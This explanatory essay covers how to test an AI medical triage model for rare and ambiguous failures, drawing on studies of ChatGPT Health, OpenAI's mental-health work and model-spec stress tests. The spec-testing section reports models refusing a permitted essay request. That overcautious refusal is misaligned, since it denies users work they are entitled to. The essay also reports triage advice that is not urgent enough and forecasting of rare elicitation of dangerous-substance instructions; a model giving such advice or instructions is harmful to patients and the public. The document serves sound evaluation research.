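Developers often include extra hard cases in a test on purpose, because a random sample has too few. Suppose hard cases are 35% of the test but only 10% of real use, and the model gets 60% of them and 95% of the easy ones right. The raw score is

0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 95% = 82.75%.

To estimate accuracy in use, the developers keep the two accuracies and replace the shares:

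0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 95% = 91.5%.

The extra hard cases were still worth collecting because they make the 60% estimate more precise. With 350 hard questions in a test of 1,000, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a random test, which would include only 100 hard questions.

The best source for the 10% figure is a random sample of real conversations. If 40 out of 400 are hard, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%, which puts accuracy in use between about 90.5% and 92.5%. The doctors must use the same definition of "hard" for both sets, and it can't be "the model got this wrong", because accuracy on hard cases would then be zero by definition. They could instead define it by features of the case or by the results of an earlier model.

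Reweighting also assumes that the hard cases in the test resemble those that come up in real use. If experts wrote the test cases to fool the model, the real ones may be easier. If the model were 75% accurate on real hard cases, the estimate would rise to 93%.

Reweighting can't correct for cases that aren't in the test. If the Good–Turing estimate is that 3% of use involves kinds of cases missing from the test, the 91.5% accuracy applies only to the other 97%. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 88.8%, if the model gets all the new kinds wrong, to 91.8%, if it gets them all right. Pal and colleagues use the same weighted average to separate the errors that a better model could fix from those that need more data.

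### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

The rule of three treats every passed case alike, but some come much closer to failing than others. Suppose the model answers two questions about fever 1,000 times each, and never recommends aspirin for one but recommends it ten times for the other. In a test with one answer per question, the model would probably pass both.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures in a much larger set of queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance p that it produces the bad behaviour, and track how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. In many cases, −ln p for the query with the highest p shrinks by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

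Suppose that one triage query in 100 has a chance of at least 0.1% of producing the aspirin advice, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.91 and 4.61, a fall of one third. If the pattern continues, it can be extended like this:

| One query in | −ln p | Chance of the bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

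A test of 1,000 queries can provide a forecast for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores rather than to two points, on a scale where this pattern is linear.

The tests mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, on several Claude models. Each forecast used at most 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three couldn't have forecast the probability for the worst query at all.

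Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. Bad triage advice can be worded in many ways, so the developers would have to generate hundreds of replies to each question and have a proxy grader mark them. The forecast would then cover only the failures that the grader can detect.

Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real messages, marked as toxic, that people had sent to chatbots, and scored how likely the model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper also shows that the forecast can be badly wrong when the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in use. For example, near misses on 1,000 ordinary fevers can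 help predict how badly a model will handle the worst of 100,000 ordinary fevers, but not how it will handle a fever in a child without a spleen.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Estimates from 30% of its queries reliably predicted the risk on the other 70%. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, so the two parts were probably much more alike than test queries and real queries are.

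Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, but nobody has shown that it works for professional advice.

### Finding the cases that the rules don't settle

Ambiguous cases need to be covered in the doctors' written standard as well as in the test. A test may include many cases of fever on a Friday evening, for example, while the standard has no guidance on how to handle them. Developers can find such gaps by checking where several models give different answers.

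Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this for model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They worked like this:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Language models wrote requests in which the two values conflict. One user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.
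3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request.
4. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.
5. The disagreement on a request was the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure.

Researchers compared language models' answers to more than 300,000 varied requests and found that the models differed substantially on over 70,000. Three language models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five answers failed on 0.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

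The five answers behind the second figure took different approaches, so if all of them break some rule, the rules may contradict each other. In one example, refusing a request broke the rule to assume good intentions, while granting it broke a rule on safety. In another, all the models rightly refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed them all, so the specification gave the models no reason to prefer the more helpful answer.

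The judges also often disagreed with each other (kappa of 0.42). Zhang and colleagues checked examples and found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. For example, two judges differed over whether an explanation of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer about financial advice. A developer could use such disagreements to find the sentences in the rules that need rewriting.

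But models can also agree on a wrong answer. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present any point of view on request. A search for disagreement would miss this, just as two teams with the same training miss the same failures. The requests were written to cause conflict, so the percentages don't measure how often unclear rules matter in ordinary use. No human experts graded the answers, so some apparent contradictions could be misreadings by the judges.

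For triage, the developers could run several models on the same cases and give doctors the 100 cases on which the models disagree most. The doctors would then check the written guidance for each case. If the guidance settles 60 of them, explicitly allows a range of answers in 25 and doesn't address the other 15, that leaves 15 gaps to fill.

### OpenAI's work on mental-health conversations

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of measuring rare and ambiguous cases in a product that people use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. The company follows five steps:

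1. It maps the types of harm that might occur.
2. It measures them with tests, real conversations and research on users.
3. Outside mental-health experts review its definitions and policies.
4. It trains the model further and changes the product.
5. It checks whether the changes helped, and continues.

The definitions are detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from a network of nearly 300 clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated replies from different models, and advised on the general approach.

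| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of users in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Automated score on difficult tests, old GPT-5 → new | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |

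If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 2,000 messages would probably contain none. OpenAI therefore has to use an automatic detector, and small detection errors have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 others, so counting flags would make the problem look about eleven times as common as it is. OpenAI explains this trade-off and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

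Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests the model on conversations chosen to be difficult. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, and the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The old model's 27% is low partly because the cases were chosen this way, so the rise to 92% doesn't reliably show how much the typical conversation improved.

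The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because they come from people who treat these patients, and they show a smaller improvement than the automated scores. The two aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, before correcting for chance. A score of 92% therefore means the automatic grader found 92% of the replies consistent with OpenAI's taxonomy, not that a given psychiatrist would accept that many. Some of the conversations are probably ambiguous in the same way as the Friday-evening fever, and the published averages don't separate them.

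OpenAI has since extended the work to risks that build up over time. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described cases that span separate conversations. A user might express an intention to harm someone in one conversation and make an ordinary-looking request in another. Adding more cases to a test won't cover this if each case is a single conversation.

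To deal with the problem, a separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in serious cases. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary and how long to use it. OpenAI says that safe replies in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In its tests across several conversations, GPT‑5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the before and after scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

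All of these figures come from OpenAI, which also defined an undesired reply, chose the difficult conversations, ran the automatic grader and trained the model being graded. The clinicians provide a partial check, but they worked with OpenAI on the project. Publishing the real conversations would expose users, but OpenAI could let clinicians who weren't involved in the project grade a random sample of the flagged conversations without knowing which model had replied. Those clinicians could also write their own conversations to find out what the detector misses.

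## Testing whether good average accuracy hides failure on hard cases

Outside doctors wrote their own test cases for ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in January 2026. The results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) work out at about 81% acceptable answers overall, but only 48% of answers on clear emergencies were right. This can happen because a model can do well on most cases without learning what decides the hard ones.

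### How a shortcut earns a high score

Suppose the triage model is learning about asthma attacks from 1,000 messages that doctors have labelled. In 950 of them, a shortcut gives the right answer: patients who can still speak in full sentences can wait for an appointment, and those who can't need an ambulance. In the other 50, the patients can still speak in full sentences, but they are tiring and their inhalers have stopped helping. They need to go to hospital, but a model using the shortcut would tell them to wait.

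Fine-tuning usually minimises −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the right answer. Each case then pushes the model's output towards the right answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If p starts at 50% for every case, the 950 easy cases supply 95% of the total push, and the model learns the shortcut first. Once p reaches 99% on the easy cases but only 10% on the 50 hard ones, the total push is 9.5 from the easy cases and 45 from the hard ones. But the model can then raise p on the hard cases by memorising those 50 messages, without learning what they have in common. With GRPO, even this later push disappears for any hard case that the model fails on every attempt.

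Testing may not reveal the problem. The shortcut will score 95% on a test with the same mix of cases. If the doctors who supplied the messages thought only of textbook attacks, neither the training set nor the test will contain a patient like this one, and the shortcut will score 100%.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Researchers had already found this problem in programs that read X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues looked for subgroups that shared a single label in a data set. One example was collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray, and most of the collapsed lungs in the data already had one.

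The model scored 0.87 overall, where the score is the chance of ranking an X-ray with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) above one without. It scored 0.94 when the patient had a drain and 0.77 when there was no drain. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the model did worst on the patients it could have helped most. The labels recorded only "pneumothorax", so nobody could calculate the two separate scores until a radiologist had marked which images contained drains.

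### Scoring each slice separately

The first test is to do the same for triage and score each slice (a defined subset of cases) separately. Slicing by urgency is a good start, because overall accuracy depends on how many cases of each urgency level the test contains. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy, but half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

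Accuracy can differ greatly between types of case. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, models with a standard prompt recognised emergencies 100% of the time, but gave the right advice to only 13.4% of people who could safely look after themselves. The emergency figure has a confidence interval of 98.2% to 100%, but the test contained only two emergencies. The interval is narrow because the models answered those two cases repeatedly, so it doesn't show how they would handle other emergencies.

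Even when every case is different, a slice is usually small. Suppose the triage model gets 40 of 50 hard cases right. One standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed accuracy (0.8), n is the number of cases (50) and z is 1.96. It runs from about 67% to 89%, so the model may be failing on one hard case in three or on one in nine. Getting the margin down to about five percentage points would take around 250 hard cases. If the developers split the 50 cases into five conditions with ten cases each, a score of eight out of ten would be compatible with anything from 49% to 94%.

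Comparing two versions of a model on the same 50 cases is no easier. If the number of correct answers rises from 40 to 45, retraining may have fixed seven cases and broken two. If retraining were equally likely to fix or break a case, the nine changed cases would split at least this unevenly about 18% of the time.

Checking many slices also produces false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 slices, and each slice has 50 cases, the worst slice will typically score about 70% by chance. It makes sense to test that slice again on new cases before devoting a round of training to it.

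### Changing one decisive fact

A model can also score well on a slice for the wrong reason. For example, a model that sends every feverish baby to hospital will be right about every feverish six-week-old. To catch this, doctors can write pairs of messages that differ in one fact, and count a pair as correct only if the model handles both messages properly.

| Change to the message | What should happen to the advice |
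|---|---|
| A feverish baby is six weeks old instead of six months | It becomes "go to hospital now" |
| A feverish child has no spleen | It becomes "go to hospital now" |
| A friend says the symptoms are nothing serious | Nothing |
| A patient with suicidal thoughts mentions normal blood tests | Nothing |

If the model always recommends hospital, it gets half of the messages in the baby pairs right but no complete pair. The last two rows matter just as much, because a model that changes its advice for irrelevant reasons hasn't learned what decides the case either.

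In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 16 versions of a message from a patient with early diabetic ketoacidosis. Eight versions included a misleading remark, such as a friend's reassurance. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight versions without a misleading remark, but in only one of the eight with such a remark. A test without misleading remarks would have rated the two models equally on this case.

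Pairs take twice as much grading, and 40 correct pairs out of 50 give the same interval of 67% to 89%. The developers should also repeat each message several times, or they may attribute a chance difference to the changed fact.

### Comparing the explanation with the advice

When a reply gives reasons, doctors can check whether it mentions the fact that decides the case.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
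|---|---|---|
| **Names the decisive fact** | The model may have learned the case | It noticed the fact but misjudged its importance |
| **Doesn't name it** | It may have used a shortcut | It missed the fact, or doesn't know that it matters |

Replies in the bottom-left cell are the easiest to overlook because an accuracy score counts them as successes. If the model sends a child without a spleen to hospital only because her temperature is high, it will probably fail to send another such child whose temperature is lower.

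A reply can get the urgency right and still be poor in other ways. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT chose an acceptable level of urgency 80.0% of the time, but that only 12 of its 30 responses to crises were complete.

This check is limited because the model may have chosen "wait" for one reason and given a different, plausible one in its explanation. Explanations are still a good source of ideas for new pairs. If the model's explanation is that a patient can wait because she is speaking in full sentences, the doctors can change that fact and see whether the advice changes.

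### Cases from experts who did not train the model

All three tests can miss a gap if the doctors who trained the model also choose the slices, the pairs and the decisive facts. The developers therefore need some cases from doctors who haven't graded the model's replies or worked on its rubric, preferably from other hospitals and specialties. They should keep these cases out of training, and replace them if they retrain the model on its failures. Publishing the cases lets others check them, but later models may then be trained on them.

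OpenAI's account of ChatGPT Health illustrates why outside testing matters. OpenAI says it worked with physicians over two years and received 600,000 pieces of feedback across 30 areas of focus. That averages 20,000 per area, but the company doesn't say how many concerned emergencies, or patients who were slowly getting worse. The same network of physicians helped shape both the model and HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to evaluate it, so a kind of emergency that the network overlooked could be missing from both.

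OpenAI also says it doesn't train its foundation models on conversations in Health. That is good for privacy, but it removes one way a missed emergency could become a training case.

More data from ordinary use wouldn't necessarily expose the gap. In June, OpenAI reported that the share of health responses flagged by automatic monitors for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That share is an average over billions of messages a week, so it could fall that far with no change in how the model handles a worsening asthma attack.

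### The independent test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a misleading remark, and whether it included an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. With 16 combinations for each of the 60 versions, they had 960 messages, which they entered into ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January.

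The product had to choose one of the same four urgency levels as the triage model. Three physicians had already set the right level for half of the vignettes, which the study calls clear. For the other half, which were ambiguous, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

| Right answer | Scenarios | Answers | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
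| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Either of two levels | 15 | 480 | 96% | 3% | 0.6% |

The system was most accurate on cases of intermediate urgency and least accurate on the least and most urgent cases. The full results show that it was right for 35% of patients who could stay at home and 48% of emergencies, so its failure rates were 65% and 52%. The paper's abstract puts the 35% and 48% in brackets after the words "most dangerous failures", and Epocrates mistakenly repeated them as failure rates.

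The score of 96% on ambiguous cases is much less impressive than it looks, because "Within 24–48 hours" was an acceptable answer to 448 of the 480 messages. A program that always gave this answer would score 93% on the ambiguous cases and 63% on the whole test, but it would miss every emergency.

Failures on emergencies also had little effect on the overall rate of dangerous advice. Among the clear cases, 43 of 480 answers (9.0%) were not urgent enough, and 33 of those 43 were to emergencies. The overall rate would still have seemed unremarkable, because a systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found rates between 2% and 17.2% for other tools.

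### What the 52% consists of

There were only two emergency scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* breaks the failures down:

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 not urgent enough | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

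The failure was mostly with asthma. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for the patient with ketoacidosis in 27 of 32 answers, so reports that it misses this condition make the problem sound more general than it was.

One of the reviewers in the journal's *Peer Review File* raised this point, and also argued that the researchers hadn't really tested the model 960 times, because most of the variations hardly changed its answers. A standard approximation shows how much this matters:

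effective number of answers = answers ÷ (1 + (answers per vignette − 1) × ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same vignette. The emergencies produced 64 answers, 16 for each of four vignettes. If ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information as eight independent answers, and four failures in eight would be compatible with a true failure rate from 22% to 78%. The uncertainty is even greater because the four vignettes describe only two patients.

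In response to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 answers were right. Pooling these with the original emergencies lowers the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The researchers also ran the added tests on 27 January, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

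### Which facts changed its answers

Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an important one. For example, the difference in how often Black and white patients got advice that wasn't urgent enough could have been anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points.

In ambiguous cases, 13.3% of answers shifted to a different level with misleading remarks, compared with 3.3% without them. However, 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable, so this is better evidence that the model was easy to sway than that it became dangerous. In clear urgent and emergency cases, dangerous advice was no more common with the remarks than without them.

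The most worrying change involved a banner that ChatGPT Health can show with a link to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history. It appeared in none when the message also contained normal blood test results, even though such results don't make a suicidal patient any safer.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested five more scenarios and found that including test results did not consistently switch the banner off. For another patient, the banner appeared more often with test results than without them. It never appeared in 10 of the 14 vignettes about suicidal patients. The safeguard was unreliable, but testing only one pair of messages would have wrongly suggested that the test results were the reason.

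### Noticing the danger and advising the patient to wait

The explanations are more informative about the asthma failure. In one answer, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then said the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure, and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Several answers cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason not to treat the attack as immediately life-threatening.

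This error belongs in the top-right cell of the table above, because the model detected the warning sign but gave it too little weight. Teaching the model more facts about carbon dioxide might not help. Doctors would probably do better to write a criterion about patients who are getting worse despite treatment, and to grade replies on whether they respond to that decline.

Asking the model how sure it was wouldn't have found these mistakes. According to the peer-review file, its average stated confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and within a vignette its confidence was not reliably related to whether it was right.

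The model may have failed at the extremes because very mild and very serious cases were scarce in its training data. A reviewer suggested this, and Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted it as a possible explanation, but they couldn't test it without access to the data. A simple preference for the middle levels also can't explain the perfect score on strokes and the other textbook emergencies, which are as extreme as the asthma attack. A better fit is that the model recognises emergencies by their classic signs, but that is also only a hypothesis.

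### Whether the exam format caused the failures

OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. The first point is reasonable, because Ramaswamy and colleagues told the system to use only the information in the message, to choose one of four letters, and to answer even if it would normally ask a question. In practice, a patient might write "I've used my inhaler four times and I'm still wheezing", and the model could ask how she is breathing now.

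Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much these instructions mattered. Their first study used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a doctor's direction. Five models scored 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when they replied freely to messages written as a patient would write them. For some models, the gap was much larger on an asthma attack. With the same medical content each time, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could reply in its own words. GPT-5.2 did so in 4 answers when choosing a letter and in all 25 when replying freely. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

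An earlier version of the paper contained only this study, and it seemed to support OpenAI's objection. But the scenarios weren't the original ones, and the case of ketoacidosis was considerably more severe. The second study used the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations, on six models:

| Format | All 60 vignettes: acceptable | Four emergency vignettes: not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
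| Original message, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style message, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |

This time free replies scored slightly worse. Keeping the original wording and removing only the answer instructions hardly changed the overall score.

Every failure behind the 50% figure was a reply that told the patient to be seen the same day. The original scale has no same-day level, so the two language models that converted the replies to letters had to use either "within 24–48 hours" or "go to the emergency department now", and they used the first. Many of the free replies also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present. For an asthma patient, being seen today is much safer than waiting two days, but the score counts both as the same mistake.

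Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the original rate didn't reproduce as a stable finding across models. That seems right for the 52%, but it doesn't follow that the format caused the asthma failure. With the original prompt, the models failed at a fairly low average rate of 17% over four vignettes, but all eight failures were on the asthma vignette with no test results. The six models answered that vignette only 12 times in total, so they got it wrong two times out of three.

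They also never tested ChatGPT Health itself, because it wasn't available in their region. They note that in the original data it failed only one of the four emergency vignettes in the basic version, which had no misleading remark or obstacle to care. This comparison is too generous, because ChatGPT Health failed 15 of the 16 versions of the asthma vignette without test results, and the basic version happened to be the one it got right.

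The answer key is open to dispute too. The three physicians who set it agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.90), but they also wrote the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had collected. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked an independent doctor to consider 15 disputed replies, and the doctor's own choice of urgency fell within the accepted range only six times. These were deliberately difficult examples, so disagreement would be less common across the whole test. A developer who copies this test design should have a second group of doctors label the cases without seeing the first group's answers.

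Later evidence on breathing problems is somewhat reassuring. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice in 42 of 50 answers to high-risk respiratory questions, and advice that wasn't urgent enough in four (8%, with an interval of about 3% to 19%). The study tested a newer model on different questions from those used for ChatGPT Health, so it can't show whether OpenAI fixed the original fault. OpenAI is better placed than anyone to test how such systems perform in real-world triage, which the physician Sumant Ranji argues will be the decisive test in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*.

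### The opposite pattern in psychiatric cases

A larger set of emergencies gave very different results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk. A language model wrote one vignette for each combination at each of four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. The test therefore had 28 emergencies, compared with the four vignettes in the ChatGPT Health study.

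The chatbots gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 23 of 415 answers to emergencies, or 5.5%. If the answers were independent, the uncertainty interval would be about 4% to 8%. Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated a wider interval, 1.8% to 15.9%, after allowing for repeated use of the same cases and chatbots.

The chatbots were least accurate on cases of intermediate urgency. When the right advice was to see somebody within a week, they got it right only 19.6% of the time. Of all the wrong answers, 97.1% were too urgent. The high score on emergencies may come partly from general caution, just as a model that sends every baby to hospital gets every six-week-old right. Matching each emergency vignette with a milder one makes this visible.

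Overall accuracy was a poor guide to progress on emergencies. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.0 percentage points higher overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro but 3.6 points lower on emergencies. There were 28 emergencies, so 3.6 points is a single case, and the newer model probably wasn't worse at them. But a developer who saw only the overall gain could easily have assumed that the newer model was better at emergencies too.

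The remaining mistakes resembled the asthma failure. The chatbots often recognised that a patient had severely deteriorated, but recommended care within 24–48 hours because the patient lacked a classic sign of an emergency, such as an active intention to commit suicide. They reported high confidence in all 23 of these answers.

The test was easier than real use in one respect, because every message contained all the facts needed for a decision, and the typical message was more than 500 words long. Its labels were also less certain than those in the ChatGPT Health study. When 50 clinicians rated the vignettes independently, pairs of them agreed 63.1% of the time (kappa 0.50). Scoring the chatbots against these ratings instead of the original labels raised the failure rate on clear emergencies only slightly, to 8.1%.

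Two teams, working with different models and illnesses, thus saw models identify a serious decline but not act on it without a classic sign. The developers of the triage model could test for this directly by asking outside doctors for 50 cases of patients who are getting worse but still look fairly well, five from each of ten conditions, and a stable counterpart for each. Grading the 100 replies would take a doctor about a day. Five pairs per condition would reveal only very large differences between conditions, but that may be enough to choose a remedy. If nearly all the failures concern asthma, the model needs more asthma cases. If they are spread across most conditions, the doctors should add a criterion about deterioration to the rubric, because more cases of any one illness would leave the other nine uncorrected.

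## Deciding when to stop and which cases to leave to people

Suppose the developers add the asthma cases, retrain the model and send it back to the outside doctors, who then find a different fault. This could go on for years, so the developers have to decide whether another round is worth doing, and whether the model can answer patients without a doctor reading each reply. The second decision can vary by type of case, since a model may be good enough to handle ordinary colds alone long before it should handle chest pain.

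### Reading the yield of each round

The developers can start by counting the new types of failure that each round turns up. Suppose four rounds, with the same number of expert hours in each, find 40, 22, 12 and 7. Each count is about 0.55 times the one before. If that ratio, r, stays the same, the number still to be found is

7 × (r + r² + r³ + …) = 7 × r ÷ (1 − r) = 7 × 0.55 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 9.

About four of those nine should turn up in the next round, but the forecast depends heavily on r. A ratio of 0.5 would leave 7 types, and a ratio of 0.7 would leave 16. With counts this small, chance alone can change the ratio a lot. Retraining can also create new failures, which the developers can check for by running each newly found case on the previous version of the model. If that version handled most of them correctly, the updates are creating new problems and the formula doesn't apply.

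A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every type of failure is equally easy to find. Suppose the model really has 77 obvious types and 100 obscure ones, and each round finds 49% of the remaining obvious types but only 2.5% of the remaining obscure ones. To the nearest whole number, the first four rounds would again find 40, 22, 12 and 7, but about 96 types would be left instead of the 9 the formula predicts. The difference would only become visible in later rounds. The eighth round should find less than one new type if the ratio is constant, but would still find about two if there are 100 obscure types. A small but steady yield therefore suggests that many obscure types remain.

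A yield of zero doesn't prove success either, because doctors who have run out of ideas will find nothing new however many faults the model has left. The best test is to give a fresh team the same number of hours with the current model, without showing them the list of known failures. If they find only one new type of failure, the model probably has few faults left, but if they find a dozen, the yield was low mostly because the first team had run out of ideas. Ziegler and colleagues saw something like this when they attacked their own classifier and found more blatant failures than their contractors had.

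Developers could similarly try cases from a new source, such as messages from another country, or from winter if the earlier ones came from summer. When two teams search the same version of the model, developers can also use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many cases both teams missed, a method called capture–recapture.

### A medical system that experts kept correcting

There is a good precedent for correcting a system one failure at a time. Ripple-down rules are a way of building expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists. Paul Compton and other researchers in Sydney developed the method, and it works like this:

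1. The system applies its rules to a real case, and an expert checks the conclusion.
2. If the conclusion is wrong, the system lists the differences between this case and the stored case that prompted the faulty rule.
3. The expert picks the differences that matter, and these become an exception to the rule.
4. The system stores the new case alongside the exception.

Suppose a triage rule recommends rest and fluids for an alert child with a fever, and the system applies it to a child without a spleen. From a list of differences between this child and the one whose case is stored with the rule, the doctor picks "no spleen" and adds an exception that sends such children to hospital. The exception applies only to cases that would have reached the fever rule, so it can't affect advice about chest pain. It also can't change the advice for the stored case, because the doctor had to choose a difference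 between the two children.

Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* summarises the argument that he and R. Jansen made for this approach in 1990. They held that experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion and can only justify it in a particular context, so developers have to collect their knowledge case by case. Shankar and colleagues later found that people work out their criteria by grading, which fits this argument.

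The first such system in routine clinical use was PEIRS, which added comments to laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that it had about 200 rules at launch and about 2,000 by the end. It had more than 950 after nine months in use, so the pathologists added rules more slowly as time went on but didn't stop. The hospital then installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to PEIRS, so nobody found out whether the pathologists would eventually have stopped adding rules.

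Experts kept adding rules in the commercial systems that followed. One collection grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and around 10 hours or less in later years. Since a rule typically takes a minute or two to add, 10 hours could still mean 300 new rules a year. The company's logs, described in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), also show that experts added knowledge for years, and just as quickly to large, old systems as to new ones. Some additions probably reflected new tests or changed preferences rather than mistakes.

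Hours spent on rules only indirectly measure how fast errors fell. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, by Compton, Preston and colleagues, reports a simulation that measures this more directly. The system started with no rules and processed 21,822 sets of thyroid results, with another program playing the expert. It was wrong on fewer than 3% of the cases, including the early ones. Triage errors would probably fall more slowly, because a real expert is less consistent than a simulated one and a parent's message is much messier than thyroid results.

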